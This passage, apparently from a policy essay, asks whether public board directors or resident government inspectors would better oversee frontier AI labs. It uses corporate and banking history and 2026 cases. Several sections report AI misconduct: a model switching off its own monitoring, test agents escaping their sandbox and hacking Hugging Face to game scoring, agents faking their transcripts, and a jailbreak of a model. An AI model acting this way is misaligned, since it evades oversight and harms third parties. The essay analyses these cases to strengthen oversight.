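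John C. S. Harrison, a government director from Indiana, testified that he learned at a board meeting in September 1872 that the railroad held 75 bonds of a small Arkansas railroad, with a total face value of $75,000. Nine months earlier, the executive committee had authorised paying $64,000 for them. Harrison thought they were worthless, and he later cited newspaper reports that such bonds sold for about seven to thirteen cents on the dollar. The railroad that held them was short of money, and Harrison moved that three directors investigate.

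The company's secretary, Edward Rollins, then told Harrison that an investigation would ruin James G. Blaine, the Speaker of the House and a fellow Republican. He withdrew the motion. According to Harrison's evidence in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Disposal of the Subsidies Granted Certain Railroad Companies* (1876), he brought another government director the next morning to hear Rollins repeat the warning. He later sent the chairman of a House committee investigating the railroad a list of questions for Rollins, then a letter that left out Blaine's name. The committee never asked the questions, and the chairman did not reply to the letter.

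Blaine himself questioned Harrison at the 1876 hearing and established that Harrison had never mentioned the bonds in the government directors' annual reports to the Secretary of the Interior. Harrison agreed that the directors should have reported the bonds, and that the company's books did not connect Blaine with them. Rollins remembered parts of the conversation differently. He said he had only passed on a report that the bonds were Blaine's, and pointed out that Blaine had won re-election two days before the meeting.

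Three weeks after Harrison's letter to the chairman, the Secretary of the Interior wrote to a senator that he wanted to replace all the government directors, including Harrison. The secretary said there was no personal objection to Harrison, and nothing in the testimony proves that the letter was the reason. Harrison said the plan was abandoned after strong opposition. His account still shows how vulnerable the directors were, since they served for a year at a time and the politicians who reappointed them might be friends of the people the directors ought to report.

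Harrison had good access to information. He read the executive committee's order in the committee's own book and showed it to a lawyer preparing the government's lawsuit, though the suit failed for other reasons. The government directors also campaigned against a coal company that Harrison believed was swindling the United States out of at least $500,000 a year, and they did put that dispute on record. They were more willing to confront a supplier than to confront the Speaker of the House.

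Government directors could also side with the railroad against the government. The Union Pacific owed the government 5% of its net earnings once the line was complete, and it claimed that the line was not complete until October 1874. Davis writes that "obsequious government directors" readily endorsed that date. The Supreme Court later ruled that the company owed the 5% from November 1869, almost five years earlier.

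In 1878 Congress created a separate office in the Interior Department to examine railroads' accounts. The government directors remained until the bankrupt company was sold and reorganised in 1897.

### Comsat

Congress tried again in 1962, when it created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to own the American part of a global satellite system. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes the law as a compromise between leaving satellites entirely to the telephone companies and having the government own them. Under the U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, Comsat was to be a for-profit company, not a government agency.

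The president appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors for three-year terms, with the Senate's consent, as *Public Law 91-3* sets out. Telephone and other communications companies originally elected six others, and the remaining stockholders elected six. The law gave the president's appointees no staff, special duties or instructions to report to anyone. It was therefore unclear how their role was supposed to differ from that of the other directors, a question Herman Schwartz took up in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965.

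Presidents sometimes appointed directors whose backgrounds did not suggest a watchdog. The White House (1975) announced that Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors, would serve another term on Comsat's board. His experience running a large company may have been useful to Comsat, but its stockholders could have elected someone like him.

The government had other ways to learn about Comsat, so the company's public directors had less to add. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-624* (1962) required the president to provide for continuous review of the satellite system, including Comsat's own activities, and the Federal Communications Commission also regulated the company.

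The telephone companies had the more obvious conflict of interest on Comsat's board, since they were its owners, customers and potential rivals. In an interview for COMSAT History, Joseph Charyk, the company's first president, recalled that their directors stayed out of detailed discussions about how Comsat should enter the domestic market. If all six of those directors stood aside, the three appointed by the U.S. president would make up a third of the remaining board. Conflict-of-interest rules can thus give a small group of directors more influence, but a lab might also use them to ask a public director to leave whenever the board discussed a dispute with the government.

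It is hard to point to a major decision that Comsat's three government appointees changed. Comsat had no scandal like Crédit Mobilier, so they had less to uncover, and their record is a weak test of government-appointed directors. The seats disappeared after Congress lifted Comsat's special ownership restrictions in 2000 and Lockheed Martin bought the company.

### Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money for new loans. Congress turned it into a stockholder-owned company in 1968 but let the president keep appointing some of its directors, eventually five of 18, to one-year terms. The law reserved some of these seats for people from homebuilding, mortgage lending and real estate, and one for someone who had represented consumers or worked on low-income housing. Those three industries benefited when Fannie Mae grew, so the president's appointees were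 not especially likely to argue for caution.

In September 2004, Fannie Mae's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, reported serious accounting violations. In its full report in 2006, it concluded that managers had manipulated earnings, partly to reach the targets that triggered their bonuses. Fannie Mae corrected its accounts, which reduced its past profits by about $6.3 billion, and paid a $400 million penalty.

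The regulator criticised the whole board for failing to inform itself or act independently of senior managers. A separate inquiry, which the board commissioned from former senator Warren Rudman, found that managers had given directors incomplete and sometimes misleading information about accounting. The president's appointees received the same papers as the other directors and are not known to have warned anyone about the problems. They had no staff of their own to check the calculations.

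The regulator had examiners and could demand the underlying records, but it also acted late. It had supervised Fannie Mae for about a decade and began a special examination only after similar problems came out at the company's sister, Freddie Mac, in 2003. The case is still evidence for supervisors over directors, because the regulator eventually did the technical work that exposed the problem.

President George W. Bush's administration stopped appointing directors to Fannie Mae's board in 2004. It argued that presidential appointments encouraged investors to think that the government guaranteed the company's debts. Congress abolished the appointed seats in July 2008, weeks before the government took control of the company to keep it from failing.

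### India's central bank

India's arrangement comes closest to putting a supervisor on the board. After India nationalised its largest banks in 1969, the law gave each one a director with supervisory experience. The central government appointed this director on the recommendation of the Reserve Bank of India, which is the country's central bank and supervises its banks. A second seat went to a government official. Unlike the Comsat and Fannie Mae appointees, the Reserve Bank's nominee had the support of an agency that understood the business and could act on what he learned.

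The Reserve Bank itself came to dislike the arrangement. If its nominee sits on a board that approves a large loan and the loan goes bad, the Reserve Bank must judge a decision its own representative helped make. Raghuram Rajan, who led it from 2013 to 2016, told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that the Reserve Bank was a referee in lending, not a player. He wrote that its nominees had no experience of commercial lending, could do little more than check that banks followed their procedures, and gave the illusion that the regulator was in control. He added that nearly every governor had asked the government for permission to withdraw them.

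McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly worry that regulators could come to trust AI labs' unusual governance structures and oversee the labs too little. They think this may be the greatest risk of such structures.

A fraud at Punjab National Bank shows how little a director may see. In February 2018 the bank disclosed that employees at one Mumbai branch had issued unauthorised guarantees for years, eventually worth about $2 billion. The employees sent the guarantees through an international messaging system that was not connected to the bank's main records, so the transactions did not appear in the accounts that directors reviewed. Ordinary supervision did not prevent the fraud either. The Reserve Bank said it had warned banks in 2016 about misuse of the messaging system, but Punjab National Bank had not fixed the weakness.

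The Reserve Bank can also add directors to the board of a private bank that worries it. These appointees are closer to Stone's special directors. In May 2019 it appointed a former deputy governor to the board of Yes Bank, but the bank still needed a rescue the following March. In December 2021 it put one of its officials on the board of RBL Bank, whose chief executive went on leave the same weekend, and RBL stayed in business. Two cases are too few to show how much the directors contributed, especially since the Reserve Bank was also using its other powers. But a temporary appointment at a troubled bank at least gives the director a definite job, and the other directors can see that the regulator is losing patience.

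### Poor design or a poor role?

Defenders of public directors can say that most of these appointees never had a fair chance. They were a minority, often served for only a year and had no independent staff, and politicians chose some of them for reasons unrelated to oversight. Governments have had more success when they controlled the board. After General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, the U.S. Treasury owned about 61% of the company and chose many of its directors. Within five months the new board had pushed out the chief executive because it thought he was changing the company too slowly. The government's leverage was considerable, but it came from owning the company, and the board used it to restore profits.

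The failure of government directors at the Union Pacific is hard to blame entirely on the design of their role. They had a quarter of the board seats, places on every committee and a legal duty to report, which is more than most modern proposals would give government directors. Harrison found a suspicious payment and knew whom to tell, but he had no protection from the people who appointed him, and the recipient did not want the information.

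Those faults might be easier to fix than the ones at Fannie Mae and Punjab National Bank, where the directors did not know there was anything to report. Longer terms and an independent appointing body would have helped Harrison. A director at Fannie Mae would have needed accountants with access to the underlying records, and a director at an AI lab would need engineers with access to the training logs. Stone's plan included a staff for this reason, but that staff would do much the same work as resident inspectors.

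## Who would learn more about a dangerous decision, and sooner?

A public director without a technical staff would learn about safety decisions mostly from managers. Before a meeting, directors usually get a packet with the budget, the release schedule, a summary of the main risks and the choices management wants them to approve. A resident inspector would begin by reading raw logs and test results and talking to the engineers who have doubts about them.

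In the training run described earlier, where a model switched off its own monitoring, an inspector could read the report of the failed test on the day an engineer filed it. But there might be hundreds of other reports that day, and the inspector could easily miss this one. The inspector might not know why managers were so keen to continue, either. Suppose the lab has promised investors a new model by December, and a month's delay would put its next round of funding at risk. A director would probably have known that long before, but might never hear about the failed test.

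The inspector's gap is easier to fill than the director's. Bank examiners already read the papers that go to a bank's senior managers and board, and a statute could give AI inspectors the same right. A director cannot fill their own gap by reading board papers more carefully, because managers have already chosen what goes in them.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside.

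Some of the directors later said they had often been the last to know. Toner testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she described this as part of a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. In a 2024 podcast interview, she had also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times.

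Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness.

Musk's lawyer made a more serious claim, that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert on nonprofit governance, assuming the lawyer could prove this, told the court that a board could not accept such conduct.

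The outside directors learned much of what they knew from senior employees who bypassed the chief executive. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had compiled a 52-page memo for the directors about Altman's conduct. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Brockman said Murati was the only manager who knew in advance. The board made her interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming service Twitch.

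On November 20, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). By November 22, Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

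Altman disputes Toner's account. He said in 2024 that the board had discussed OpenAI's release plans, and that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for about eight months before the chatbot came out. But he conceded that he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

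The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the old board had the authority to act and had described its reasons accurately. But the firm found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

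OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, selected the firm that conducted the review and oversaw the process (OpenAI (2023)). The findings may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them. Toner and McCauley said after the review that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

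The crisis suggests that directors with full legal control of a lab could still doubt what its chief executive told them. Given WilmerHale's findings, it is poor evidence that they overlooked a dangerous model. A government-appointed director would have depended on the same chief executive for information. A resident inspector would probably have known about ChatGPT before its launch, because the inspector could have asked the employees who were preparing it.

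### What Blue Bell's directors did not hear

Managers can also fail to tell a board what inspectors have found. Between 2009 and 2014, federal and state regulators cited the ice cream maker Blue Bell for food-safety violations at all three of its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware case about the company's contaminated ice cream, a stockholder alleged that managers left these violations out of their regular reports to the board, according to JD Supra.

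In the year before the outbreak, managers also received ten reports of listeria, a bacterium that can kill. The minutes of that year's board meetings mentioned none of them, according to the complaint as summarised in VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell began a limited recall in February 2015, and StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill* says the directors first discussed the problem two days later. The company eventually recalled everything it made, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers.

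Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* points out that these facts remain allegations, because the court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead. The directors argued in their defence that Blue Bell had to meet food-safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. According to Spivey, Phillips and Pryor's *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019), the court replied that nominal compliance with the regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

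If the complaint is right, inspectors knew about the conditions at Blue Bell's plants years before its directors did. A public director would have received the same incomplete reports as the rest of the board, but could have fixed that with almost no effort by making a standing request for every letter from regulators and every positive test. AI labs do not yet receive such letters, so a director there would first need someone to carry out the inspections. The case also shows the limits of inspection, since the inspectors' notices did not prevent the outbreak.

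### How long a board would wait

Suppose a board meets every 90 days and a problem is equally likely to arise on any day between meetings. If it arises just after a meeting, the directors will not hear about it for almost 90 days. If it arises just before one, they could hear at once. The average wait is half the interval:

90 ÷ 2 = 45 days

That assumes managers can add the problem to the agenda at the last minute. If they finish the board papers a week before each meeting, anything that comes up in the final week has to wait for the next one, and the average wait rises to 52 days. If there is only a 50% chance that managers raise the problem at any given meeting, they will on average leave it out of one meeting before raising it. Ignoring the deadline for papers, the average wait is then 45 + 90 = 135 days.

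An inspector who checks the logs every day and has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the problem each time would take about ten days on average to notice it. The daily chance would have to fall to about one in 45 before the inspector was as slow as a board that met quarterly and whose managers reported everything. This comparison somewhat favours inspectors because it assumes that each day's chance is independent of the days before. An inspector who misreads a warning sign on Monday will probably misread it on Tuesday too, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse went unrecognised for years.

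A board can hold an emergency call within hours instead of waiting for its next scheduled meeting. But someone has to ask for the call, so it helps only if a manager thinks the problem is serious or a director has heard about it some other way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are supposed to be isolated from the internet, and turned off some of their usual safeguards. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

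The dates below come mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The last column is inference about who could have known, assuming a resident inspector had access to logs, security alerts and staff.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have known (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents start leaving each other messages in Artifactory and use it to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. | A resident who talked to that team |
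| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network. Staff find the message board but let the test continue. | A resident who received security alerts |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory. They rebuild it, and the tests resume. | The same resident, and directors if someone had called an emergency meeting |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and, from July 11, attack Hugging Face. | A resident, but probably only if monitoring had flagged the activity |
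| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. | Everyone, though not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compare evidence. | Directors, through an emergency call |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack. | Everyone |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. | The public learns most of the details |

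A resident's best chance came on June 27, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI's responders had already found that agents from a cybersecurity test were exchanging messages and probing the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Without searching the logs, a resident who saw the alert could have asked in one conversation why agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating, and then called the agency.

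The resident might still have accepted the judgement of the staff, who knew the systems better, but could at least have passed the information up. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand its importance, even after they dealt with the compromise of Artifactory on July 5 and 6. Those leaders could not have told the company's directors about something they did not know. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

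A quarterly board meeting would probably have come too late. If its date was unrelated to the incident, it had a 14 in 90 chance, or about one in six, of falling in the 14 days between the June alert and the attack. On average, the next meeting after June 27 would have been on August 11, three weeks after OpenAI told the public.

An emergency call could have come as early as July 5, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff rebuilt the system, fixed the weakness they had found and resumed the tests two days later, so they do not seem to have seen it as a crisis for the board. A more realistic date is July 20, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI says its safety governance process, which includes the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, has since reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

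Once the attack was under way, a resident would have had much less of an advantage. The resident would have relied on OpenAI's own monitoring, which did not lead staff to the agents' activity until July 19.

A regulator might also have linked the two companies' evidence sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and found that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. If it had reported that name to an agency with a resident inspector at OpenAI, the agency might have made the connection before July 20. A director of OpenAI would have had no access to Hugging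 Face's evidence.

The public had to wait longest for an outside account. METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis came out 44 days after the attack ended (covered in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Would either overseer understand the evidence?

Early access is of little use to an overseer who cannot interpret what it reveals. Nobody has settled which safety measures are good enough for frontier AI, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think regulators may lag further behind companies in expertise in AI than in other industries. The Hugging Face investigation lends this concern some support, since even specialists struggled with the evidence.

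The METR and Redwood team had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 100 years to read them all.

AI agents did most of the reading instead, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and writing well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, they thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

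The logs were not fully reliable because agents had learned to run one command while making their transcripts show another. The team found this in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests of the technique, and more careful tampering would have been harder to spot. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the field lacks "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents work together.

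This seriously weakens the idea that an inspector can find out the truth just by opening the logs. An inspector would need computing power, specialist colleagues, and copies of the records that agents cannot alter. But the METR team had six days to reconstruct a huge incident after it happened. On June 27, an inspector would have had one alert and a short explanation from the staff who had looked into it.

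How hard it is for an inspector to get an answer also depends on the question. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a model would deceive its developers under different conditions, and METR did not try to settle that in its investigation. An inspector needs much less science to find out whether isolated agents stayed isolated, whether monitoring was running, or whether the lab ran a test it had promised.

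Time inside the company also helps overseers interpret what they see. The METR team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to understand how OpenAI had put the data together. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. A resident inspector would have more time to correct such mistakes.

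A director would probably receive a manager's summary of this kind of analysis and find it harder to check. But some useful questions need little technical knowledge. After the incident, a director could have asked why the decision to continue the test on June 27 was left to on-call staff, and who should make it next time. To ask that in time to prevent the attack, the director would have needed to hear about the alert within two weeks.

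## Who could change or stop the decision?

Suppose an overseer learns in time that the model in training switched off its own monitoring. The overseer could try to persuade managers to pause, tell people outside the company, vote on or veto the decision, or obtain a legal order. Neither a resident inspector nor a public director can do all of these by default.

| Kind of leverage | Resident inspector | Public director |
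|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Can press staff at every level | Can press senior managers and the other directors |
| Publicity | Depends on the agency: the NRC publishes its residents' assessments, but bank examiners' findings stay confidential | Very little, because directors must keep company secrets; a statute could allow reports to an agency or the public |
| Vote or veto | None; a statute could require the inspector's consent at set stages | One vote; the charter or a statute could add a veto on listed matters |
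| Legal order | None alone; the agency can issue one if a statute allows it | None; a statute could let the director ask an agency for one |

Overseers rely mostly on persuasion, and the bank supervisors in New York rarely took formal action. But managers listen partly because of what might happen if they don't. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that reviewing a model without any consequences is not meaningful oversight. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have almost no way to impose consequences, although some of them can publish.

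Publicity is slow, and it only helps if the customers, investors or legislators who read the news can do something about the decision. It is also hard to use twice, because staff will be more guarded with an overseer who has just embarrassed the company.

### One vote in nine

On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, a motion to pause the training run needs five votes. The public director's vote changes the result only if the other eight directors split four against four. There are 70 ways to pick which four of the eight oppose management. If each director decides by tossing a coin, there are 256 equally likely ways for the eight to vote, so the chance of a tie is:

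70 ÷ 256 ≈ 27%

Directors are usually much more inclined than that to back the managers they hired. If each of the eight independently backs management with probability 0.9, the chance of a tie is:

70 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.5%

If the board held one such vote a month, the public director would wait about 18 years on average to cast a decisive one.

The chance of a tie depends heavily on whether directors vote independently. Suppose all eight back management on four decisions out of five, but on the fifth each tosses a coin. Each director still backs management 90% of the time, yet the chance of a tie rises to about 5%. If they always follow the chief executive, it falls to zero. A single vote therefore matters most when the board is already divided.

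A director who argues well can have more influence than their own vote gives them. If the director's case against continuing lowers the chance that each colleague sides with management from 90% to 70%, the chance that the board votes for a pause rises from about 0.5% to 19%. This is another reason to give a public director technical staff, since a log file is more likely to change colleagues' minds than a general worry.

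Extra public seats also make a pause more likely, and the effect grows quickly. Suppose the public directors on a nine-member board always vote together for a pause, and each of the others independently backs management nine times in ten. Two public directors would win about 3% of the time, three about 11%, and four about 41%. Five would be a majority on their own. The Sanders bill aims for up to half the seats. On a ten-member board, that would let the public directors block any motion, but they would need a sixth vote to order a pause. Even a majority may not be enough in practice. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

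### A veto on listed matters

Delaware law lets a company's charter give one director more voting power than the others. A charter or a federal statute could list safety matters that need the public director's consent, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model, or letting a model work inside the company with less monitoring. The director could then block any proposal on those matters, however the other eight voted. The director could also bargain, for instance by agreeing to a release if the lab first fixed its monitoring.

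But the training run is already under way, and if managers can continue it without asking the board, the director has nothing to veto. A motion to pause it would still need five votes. For the veto to apply, the list would have to require that the run stop automatically when monitoring fails and restart only with the director's consent.

The U.S. government already has a veto of this kind at U.S. Steel. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", a single share that requires the president's consent for certain decisions, including moving jobs abroad and closing some plants early. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while promising not to lay anyone off. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that the government would use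 its share. The threat of a veto was enough, but the plan also shows how a company might try to get around a list of decisions that need consent, since a plant that keeps its workers but processes no steel is arguably still open.

A lab would have more ways to do this than a steel company. It could keep a training run just under the size limit, divide one run into two, or call a release a "preview". A longer list would cover more of these tricks, but the board would also have to make decisions that engineers now make in an afternoon. If the director was ill or refused everything, the lab might be unable to fix a security flaw in a model that people were already using.

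A time limit on the director's veto would reduce the risk of deadlock. For example, the veto could lapse after 14 days unless a government agency confirmed it. The director could still stop a dangerous step at once but could not hold up the company indefinitely, and the agency, with its larger staff, would review the evidence. If the agency was slow, the lab might wait out the two weeks, so the director would depend on the agency nearly as much as an inspector does.

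### The agency behind the inspector

When managers ignore an inspector, the result depends on whether the agency is willing to act. Silicon Valley Bank left its supervisors' findings unresolved for months and faced few consequences, while the limit on its growth kept Wells Fargo under pressure for more than seven years.

Suppose an agency agrees with half of its inspector's recommendations to pause a training run, and issues the order in time in half of those cases. A quarter of the inspector's recommendations would then lead to a pause. These figures are invented, but they show why an inspector without a vote could have much more influence than a director with one. The inspector would have no such influence if the agency had no legal power to pause training.

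Under the plan from Wills, an AI supervisor could delay a model's deployment, require changes to it, prohibit it altogether or undo it afterwards. Supervisors could also stagger a release to give institutions critical to safety time to adapt before everyone else gets the model. None of these powers would directly stop the training run, but revoking the developer's licence could.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, when supervision could achieve it, and when the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how officials would use powers they do not yet have.

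*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank examiners, to check each developer's safety practices. Examiners who saw an imminent risk of severe harm that the existing rules did not cover would have to report it immediately. A senior official named in the statute could then halt training, internal use or release.

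If that official ordered a pause at nine on Monday morning, it would take effect at once and lapse at nine on Thursday unless the government had asked a court to extend it. A request would keep the pause in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To extend the pause, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. One failed test in a simulated task might not meet that standard, especially if the lab's own engineers thought the test was poor.

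ARI proposes a second option that may suit the training run better. Each developer would have to state in advance, in its published safety framework, when it would stop training or deployment. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the question. The regulator would only have to show that the developer had reached a stopping point it had set itself. But the rule could halt work unnecessarily if officials disputed safeguards too readily.

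Congress has considered narrower emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down. It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

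The power to stop a company matters because fines can be too small to deter it. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. If a week's pause would cost a lab $50 million, it could instead break one rule all week, pay at most $7 million in fines, and save at least $43 million.

### Two interrupted releases in the United States

The U.S. government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 came about in different ways. The Anthropic case reportedly began when Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Claude Fable 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and he refused because he thought the jailbreak was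 too narrow to justify withdrawing them.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not identify those users in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company still supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

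Commerce let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. According to DW, it lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. In 18 days, the government had gained some influence over models Anthropic had not yet released. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls.

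The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often sent these letters to companies selling chips to particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

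Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main objection. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers to prompts, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. However, the rules do not treat sharing object code (the machine-readable form of a program) with a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though an expert can use it to reconstruct something like the original source code.

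*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more favourable, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in War on the Rocks). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

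The government only made a request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers had to get government clearance first. Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

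The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it broadly on July 9, about two weeks after the request. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was formally correct, because testing is voluntary under Trump's June 2 order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

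In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI strategy and was about to join OpenAI, called this an involuntary licensing system. He mainly complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Ball's new job gave him an interest in the matter, but the Anthropic case supports him. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but that did not protect it from the June order.

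These cases weaken the argument that the government needs someone inside a lab to have leverage over it. An order or even a telephone call worked within days, whereas a single public director would probably have been outvoted. But the government acted on Fable 5 after hearing from another company's chief executive, and Anthropic disputed whether the flaw was serious. An inspector at Anthropic could have checked the jailbreak and the company's safeguards before officials decided. Officials might then have chosen a narrower remedy, or had better evidence for the one they chose.

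Export controls on foreign users would also be a poor way to pause a training run, unless the government cut off the foreign engineers working on it.

### Powers in Europe and the states

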